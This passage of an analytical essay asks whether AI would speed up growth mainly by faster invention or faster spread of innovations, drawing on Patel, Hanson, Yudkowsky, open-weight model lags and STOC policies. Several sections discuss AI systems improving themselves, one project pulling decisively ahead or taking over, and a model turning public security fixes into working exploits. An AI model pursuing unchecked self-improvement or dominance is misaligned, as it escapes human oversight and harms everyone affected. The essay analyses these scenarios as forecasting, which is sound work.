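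Keeping a separate model for each customer would also be expensive. Chips run a model efficiently only when they handle thousands of requests with the same weights. Patel estimates that a person using their own version might get less than a hundredth as much from the same computing power. Large organisations could therefore benefit from continual learning well before individuals do. Merging many separately trained versions may be harder than updating one, though Patel expects developers to solve this in time.

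A shared model could spread mistakes as easily as skills. Patel asks how developers would stop a user from teaching it something malicious. A check before release is not enough if the model changes every day. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) also warns that many methods of testing and training AI assume a fixed model. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections. Also checking each batch of lessons before merging it would lengthen the adoption lag between copies.

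Patel's forecast now depends more on AI automating AI research than on pooling. In June 2025, he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks today's models lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he writes that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor. If he is right that automated researchers will supply the missing abilities, AI would first speed up the production of innovations, and that would then improve their spread.

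### AI as adviser and worker

Copying skills between machines raises output only if people use the machines. One way to use them is to ask for advice, which makes existing knowledge easier to find and understand. A clockmaker with an idea for a pump can describe the problem to an AI model instead of searching for the right manual and learning its vocabulary.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents gained little. We would expect this pattern if the assistant was spreading the best agents' methods to the others.

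AI can also do the work itself and bring the technique with it. A firm with an AI bookkeeper does not have to learn bookkeeping, so the AI resembles the seeds in Hanson's account of farming. Migrants have also carried techniques with them, as Inuit migrants did with the kayak.

In a December 2025 essay, Patel argues that good enough AI would spread quickly. He says the common explanation for AI's limited use, that every new technology takes time to spread, is "cope", an excuse for models that are not yet good enough. He quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately. An AI worker with the same abilities should be even easier to take on, because it could read a company's files in minutes and learn from the company's other AI workers. It would also be less risky than a new employee, since the company could copy a model it had already tested.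 Patel put AI companies' revenue at about four orders of magnitude below what it would be if models could do the work of human knowledge workers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Even if methods improve quickly, companies still have to make reliable products, workers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In a 2024 survey they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

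Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a position between these two in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly, because even an enthusiastic company has to get it through legal and security reviews. He said Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude would close in four years. Growth that fast is unlikely to last, but because revenue can grow so quickly, low revenue in a single year is weak evidence about either the models or the speed of adoption.

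The comparison with immigrants also gives Patel only limited support. An immigrant accountant usually takes a job that already exists, with a manager and settled rules about who is responsible for mistakes. Many firms have no such arrangements for AI. Immigrants can also learn on the job, which Patel thinks current models can't do well. Both sides can therefore explain slow adoption today. They disagree mainly about what would happen once AI could learn like a new employee.

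The tractor shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. American farmers took about half a century, from 1910 to 1960, to switch from horses to tractors. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri found that this delay made economic sense because tractors kept improving, and horses, which needed more labour, remained competitive until wages rose. This supports Patel's suspicion that slow adoption can reflect a technology's weaknesses, and suggests that even capable AI may spread slowly where the labour it replaces is cheap.

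A farmer who bought a tractor in 1920 still had the same tractor ten years later, whereas a firm that rents an AI model can switch to the next version when it comes out. Firms therefore have less reason to wait for a better version before adopting AI, unless they would have to redesign their work for every new model.

Adoption in 2026 was extremely fast in some places. According to Patel, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. But these researchers faced few organisational barriers, and programming is among the things AI does best, so either could explain the fast adoption. A better test would be how quickly an organisation that changes slowly, such as a hospital or a tax office, adopts AI for a task that AI does well.

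### Results that people have not absorbed

Researchers in theoretical computer science also took up AI quickly, but understanding has spread more slowly. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. In early November 2026, the list for STOC 2027 had 1,665 submissions. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

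STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. These people may be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers, which matters because the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn about one another's work. The organisers also expect many more mediocre papers, so twice as many submissions does not mean twice as many good results.

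The organisers responded with rules that they describe as experiments. Each person can be an author on at most five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk in which at least one of them explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, so the final number could be lower than 1,665.

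The programme committee has 99 members, or one for every 17 papers on the list. In earlier years, a committee of that size would have had one member for every eight papers. The talks for all 1,665 papers would last about 700 hours. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but checking whether authors understand their work takes time that is already scarce.

Researchers' understanding can fall further behind their field even if they learn as well as before. Suppose a typical researcher's understanding is a lagging average of what the field has proved, with an average lag of five years. That understanding settles at 80% of what has been proved if the total grows by 5% a year, but at only 29% if it grows by 50% a year.

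How much this slows further invention depends on who makes the next discovery and on the purpose of the research. A person has to start from T, but an AI system that can use every published result may start much closer to A. Patel observes that mathematicians mainly want to extend human understanding, while an AI company can use a better training method without having a theory of why it works. Many practical innovations can also be used without such a theory.

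AI might also help people catch up with new results. STOC allows reviewers to use AI if the authors consent, and it is exploring AI tools to help both reviewers and authors, according to its *Call for Papers*. A tool that explains a proof well could help people understand it sooner, although a reviewer who relies on a summary may understand less than one who works through the proof.

### Secrecy, similar models and lost knowledge

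AI developers can slow the spread of innovations by keeping their best models to themselves. According to *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but did not release it until June. Four months is a very short adoption lag by historical standards, but it lets the developer's own researchers use the new model to work on the next one while everyone else has older tools. With continual learning, such a delay would hurt the developer more, because it would miss four months of lessons from customers. Developers have found it hard to keep their methods secret so far. Patel thinks hiring, rumours or reverse engineering may explain why no developer has kept a large lead.

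Another problem is that AI may give many people the same advice. Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI models, which are similar because developers trained them on roughly the same data. If thousands of engineers ask one model how to cool a battery, many may try the same design and miss better ones. Fully connected groups in Derex and Boyd's virus game similarly lost variety.

Patel expects AI models to grow less alike as they learn from different work. Merging all their lessons into one model would remove many of those differences. Developers may therefore have to choose between spreading each lesson quickly and letting copies work separately long enough to find different solutions.

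Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, consider knowledge that never reaches the people who could use it. In their model, AI sorts through existing knowledge and people combine what is left into new ideas. Let N be the stock of knowledge, A the level of AI technology and x the amount of knowledge that reaches researchers:

x = N/A

For a given stock of knowledge, better AI therefore passes on less of it. Researchers with too little knowledge have few ideas to combine, and those with too much are overwhelmed. If x̂ is the best amount, the model's formula for research productivity can be written as

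productivity = peak productivity × exp(−b[ln(x/x̂)]²)

Here b sets how quickly productivity falls on either side of the peak. If b is 1, researchers with half or twice the best amount are 62% as productive as they could be.

When researchers have too much knowledge, faster progress in AI helps by filtering more of it out. When they have slightly too little, faster progress worsens the shortage and lowers productivity, which Mi and colleagues call an "AI trap". When knowledge is much scarcer, faster progress raises productivity again, because society builds up more knowledge relative to the filtering. With b at 1 and simple values for the other parameters, the trap occurs when knowledge is between 61% and 100% of the best amount. Productivity in that range is at least 78% of its peak, so the loss is moderate in this example.

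Mi and colleagues warn that specialised AI tools could miss useful ideas from other fields. For example, road builders made highways safer with grooves like those used earlier on space shuttle runways, but a specialised AI tool for road builders might have discarded research on runways as irrelevant.

Even in the trap, faster AI progress raises long-run growth in the model, because society responds by moving more people into research. Long-run growth is proportional to the rate of AI progress. If AI stopped improving, knowledge would pile up until researchers could no longer cope with it, and growth would fade. That prediction is hard to reconcile with two centuries of growth before modern AI, unless A also includes older aids such as libraries and indexes.

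The model also assumes that only people can do the creative step, which is doubtful now that AI leads some research. As AI improves, it could get better at noticing that a runway surface might be useful on a road, rather than discard more. Patel thinks current AI models already have a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and that this partly explains their success in mathematics.

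## What each explanation implies for takeoff speed

Faster invention and faster spread would both raise output, but at different times and by different amounts. The equation for a lagging average, dT/dt = θ(A − T), roughly shows the difference. The rates in this example are illustrative, not forecasts.

### A worked example

Suppose the frontier of technology, A, grows at 2% a year, and average technology, T, closes a share θ = 5% of its gap to the frontier each year. T settles at 71% of A, and both grow at 2%. AI then changes the frontier's growth rate, θ, or both overnight. If AI speeds up invention, the frontier's growth rises to 30% a year, compounded continuously. If it speeds up spread, θ rises to 100%, which cuts the average adoption lag from 20 years to one.

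| What AI speeds up | Average technology after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.02 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 2% |
| Invention only | 1.03 times | 1.5 times | 4.5 times | 30% |
| Spread only | 1.26 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 2% |
| Both | 1.43 times | 4.8 times | 22 times | 30% |

If only invention speeds up, the frontier is 4.5 times as high after five years and 20 times as high after ten, so average technology falls far behind it. If only spread speeds up, average technology climbs from 71% to 98% of the frontier, a one-time gain of 37% on top of the usual 2% a year. Most of that gain comes in the first two years. After five years, average technology is at the same level in both cases, but it is growing at 16% a year with faster invention and at 2% with faster spread.

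Producing innovations faster and spreading them faster have a much larger effect together than the separate gains would suggest, because a long adoption lag leaves users much further behind the technological frontier when the frontier is moving fast.

In the example, inventors start from the frontier, however few people use it. Suppose they have to start from average technology instead, and AI makes research 15 times as productive. Long-run growth then rises to only about 12% a year if θ stays at 5%, compared with 32% if θ also rises to 100%.

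The example also puts no limit on how fast T can catch up. In the logistic version, which fitted Benhabib and Spiegel's national data better, T cannot grow faster than θ, so ten years of 30% growth at the frontier would raise average technology only 1.5-fold instead of 4.5-fold. The 30% is also an assumption. Growth at the frontier could slow as ideas get harder to find, or keep rising if the software feedback loop sustains itself.

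### When output would show the change

If AI mainly speeds up invention, the takeoff in ability comes well before the takeoff in growth. In the example, average technology is growing 4% a year after one year, 10% after three and 26% after ten. Someone watching only output would see good but not extraordinary growth of 3% in the first year, while the frontier rose by 35%.

If AI mainly speeds up the spread of innovations, output rises by 26% in the first year, 9% in the second and 4% in the third, and growth soon returns to normal. A single year's growth is therefore poor evidence for or against a new growth mode. The gap between the best and average technology is more informative. After ten years, the best technology is 6.2 times the average level if only invention speeds up, but just 2% above it if only spread does.

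The frontier might accelerate instead of growing at a steady 30%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies AI systems that help to design their successors, and argues that much depends on the generation time, or how long one round of improvement takes to feed into the next. For example, suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last. If every generation takes three months, ability keeps doubling every three months. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years.

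Real generations need time for training and experiments. If none can take less than a month, the acceleration in this example ends after about two years, and ability then doubles once a month. The paper predicts that any faster-than-exponential phase will end in roughly this way, when developers can't shorten the generation time any further. It also shows that growth can keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity at any date, so acceleration alone isn't evidence of a vertical takeoff.

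### Whether one developer could pull far ahead

The equation has a single frontier and doesn't specify whether many developers share it or one has it alone. By the end of the exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky began in 2008, Hanson thought this was their real disagreement. Both expected AI to bring very fast change, but they disagreed about whether it would be local, meaning confined at first to one system or project.

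Yudkowsky thought takeoff would probably be fast. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes his definition of a fast increase in ability as one that takes "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". In his view, an AI system could improve this quickly without help from others, because each improvement to its own program would make it better at finding the next. The system would become far more capable than anything else and could soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop.

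Hanson asked why other AI systems would not soon get the same innovations. In his view, early humans left chimpanzees behind because useful genes can't cross from one species to another. But people can copy a neighbour's innovation or trade for its products, so the pioneers of farming and industry gained an advantage without displacing everyone else. In the 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he added that Europe's industrial lead was limited because Europeans still needed to trade with people who were better at other things. By that reasoning, an AI could pull decisively ahead only if it did not need anything from others.

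Hanson's main test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, much as a self-improving AI would. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without gaining a dominant position. Hanson concluded that tools need a few brilliant ideas and also thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did little to improve the process that produced them. This is a fair distinction, because the tools did not improve the brains of the people who built them.

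Yudkowsky also doubted that others could use what a self-improving AI discovered, because a person can't install a faster neuron or a better algorithm for the cortex. In an imaginary debate he set before human civilization, a sceptic predicts that chimpanzees will keep up with humans because the two species share 95% of their genes and both should gain from trade. Yudkowsky's answer is that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than the chimpanzee's help is worth.

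This is a good argument about people but a weaker one about rival AI systems, which may be able to use one another's improvements directly. Yudkowsky himself made a similar point when he told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AI systems won't leave one another behind than that they won't, as a group, leave people behind. Innovations could therefore spread quickly among AI developers and slowly everywhere else.

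The disagreement about rivals depends largely on what makes an AI better. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many separate things it knows and can do. If architecture matters most, a project that finds several deep insights in a row could get far ahead of its rivals. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, although Hanson thought even this would be far from enough to take over the world. If content matters most, developers can build on common standards and share or sell what they have, so the whole industry advances together.

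Hanson had brain emulations in mind for much of this. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that his position has become less relevant because machine learning progressed much faster than emulation. That weakens his picture of what AI would be like more than it weakens his argument about copying, which applies to any technology that rivals can observe, buy or imitate.

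### How quickly rivals catch up

So far, rivals have caught up within months. The leading companies' models are close in capability. In the spring of 2026, the best publicly available models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored 159, 157, 156 and 155 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are further behind. Between January and May 2026, they were on average eight points, or about four months, behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found a lag of 93 days on 3 December. The leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

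Lags are longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of six to seven months for cyberattack and defence skills in October 2026, and about seven months for reasoning about pictures of half-built furniture. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cyber lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

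The true lags may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten months on tests with private data. Developers may have prepared for the public tests, on purpose or by accident. Raschka also notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before releasing it, so a rival that matched it four months after its release would be about eight months behind Anthropic.

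On the whole, this evidence supports Hanson. No developer has turned an early lead into a lasting monopoly, and anyone can now download models as capable as the best ones available less than a year ago. But the evidence doesn't show whether rivals caught up through diffusion or by finding the same methods independently.

The evidence is also weaker against Yudkowsky than it looks, because the same lag in months can mean a small or an enormous difference in ability:

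leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can handle. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would rise to 21. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

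The ratio stays the same only if the followers' lag shrinks as fast as the leader's doubling time. It might, since followers with good AI researchers can also copy and reinvent faster. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models have been improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. But if the leader keeps its best model for its own research, followers won't have the tool they would need to keep up. Mozilla's estimates also come from a period when people still did much of the research, so they don't show what would happen once AI does nearly all of it.

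### Diffusion does not have to mean slow growth

Hanson credits past jumps in growth to innovations spreading faster, yet he expects a fast takeoff from AI. In the worked example, faster spread has only a one-time effect, which might suggest a slow takeoff instead.

In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that if growth sped up by 60 to 250 times, as it did at the past jumps, an economy that now doubles every 15 years would soon double every week to month. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. In *Flexible Law Wins*, on Overcoming Bias, he also expects a shift within about five years to a doubling time of a few weeks or less.

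The figures in the 2008 article don't quite match. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by 60 gives three months, and by 250 gives about three weeks. "A week to a month" fits the 6.3-year doubling time in Hanson's preferred CES model much better, because the same division gives 9 to 38 days.

A bigger problem is that the forecast extrapolates from only two jumps, and the size of the first depends on a very unreliable estimate of growth under hunting. The timing is even less certain. Hanson counts nine doublings of the economy under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which would make the next jump overdue. But he also compares industry with the earlier growth of animal brains, which doubled 16 times before humans appeared. That comparison puts the next jump at around 2075.

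Hanson bases his forecast only on the size and timing of past jumps, so it would be the same if faster invention had caused them. The forecast is hard to reconcile with a narrow version of his diffusion explanation, because faster spread alone is unlikely to multiply the growth rate 60-fold. Better sharing would probably also have to make inventors vastly more productive, which might happen if AI systems exchange ideas while they work.

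Spread could still be extremely fast in part of the economy. A hospital can download an excellent diagnostic model and have its skill the same day, but it may then need years to decide which cases the model can handle alone, who is responsible for its mistakes, and what the doctors should do instead. Most steps in adoption require people to agree with one another, and faster computers do little to speed up processes such as public consultation.

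A similar delay occurs even when the innovation is software. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users in an update, so the model could use them before users were protected.

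The more the fast part of the economy depends on slow institutions, the more they would hold back the whole economy. Suppose the frontier grows at 30% a year, with θ at 100% in half the economy and 5% in the other half. After ten years, the fast half produces 22 times as much as before and the slow half 4.5 times as much. If the halves are independent, total output is 13 times as high. If every product needs equal amounts from both, total output is 4.5 times as high.

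*Flexible Law Wins* suggests that a new mode that remade the economy in five years would quickly conflict with existing rules. Some places need many years of discussion to change even one rule. Hanson expects the new mode to grow first where new businesses can simply start, or can get a quick decision from a few officials, and he thinks this may matter more than where the technology was invented. Slow institutions might then determine where the takeoff happens without preventing it, but only if the fast places can do without the slow ones or can persuade them to trade.

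### Growth from cheap workers

Hanson's 2008 article describes another way AI could speed up growth, by making workers cheap and quick to produce. This wouldn't require any change in how people or machines invent things or share them.

Hanson begins with the observation that no improvement to a single small industry could transform the economy. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of output in rich countries, and even a revolution in manufacturing would affect less than a tenth of the American economy. Wages, by contrast, account for about two thirds of income. He then gives three reasons why machines that can do most mental work as well as people, but no better, would make the economy grow much faster:

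- A factory can make a machine worker in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a person. Hanson thinks this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate.
- The cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, so the cost of workers would fall at that pace too.
- As the economy grew faster, people would use more computers and spend more on improving them, so computers would improve faster as well.

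For example, suppose a machine worker costs $10,000, including its equipment, and produces $10,000 of output a year. If the owners spend half of that output on more machines with the same knowledge as the first, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the number of machines grows by 40% a year, doubling about every two years. If the price then falls to $5,000, the same spending buys twice as many machines, and their number grows by 90% a year.

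An economy that depends on human workers can't grow like this. Cheap machine workers would make production less dependent on human labor, much as coal made it less dependent on land. In both cases, growth speeds up because an input that people could not easily increase no longer limits production as much. But if machine workers need chips, electricity or raw materials whose supply grows slowly, each additional machine will cost more or produce less, and growth will slow down.

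Yudkowsky objected that Hanson treated AI systems as sealed boxes, much like people but cheaper and more numerous. He doubted that standard economics predicts that doubling the population halves the economy's doubling time, and thought it mattered whether the additional minds were also faster or smarter. The objection is reasonable if growth has to come from new ideas. But in the machine example, growth comes from reinvestment, and the doubling time depends on what a machine costs and produces rather than on how many machines exist.

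This possibility weakens the contrast between the two explanations. Output could grow many times faster with no change in δ, the productivity of inventors, or θ, the speed of spread. So a jump in growth after AI arrived would not show that either explanation of the earlier jumps was right.

The three routes would also be hard to separate in practice. Hanson expects companies to train a few machines intensively and then copy the best ones, which would spread skills. Some of the copies would do research, which would raise R. Only his first reason, that factories can make workers quickly, is independent of innovation, and a doubled or quadrupled growth rate is still far too slow for the economy to double every month. He reaches monthly doubling only by assuming that computers keep improving.

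A takeoff driven mainly by cheap workers would be easy to see coming, because companies would first have to build chip factories, data centres and power stations. The leader would also have a different kind of advantage, which would come from having more chips. A rival with an equally good model but half as many chips would have half as many workers, and could not catch up by copying the leader's model.
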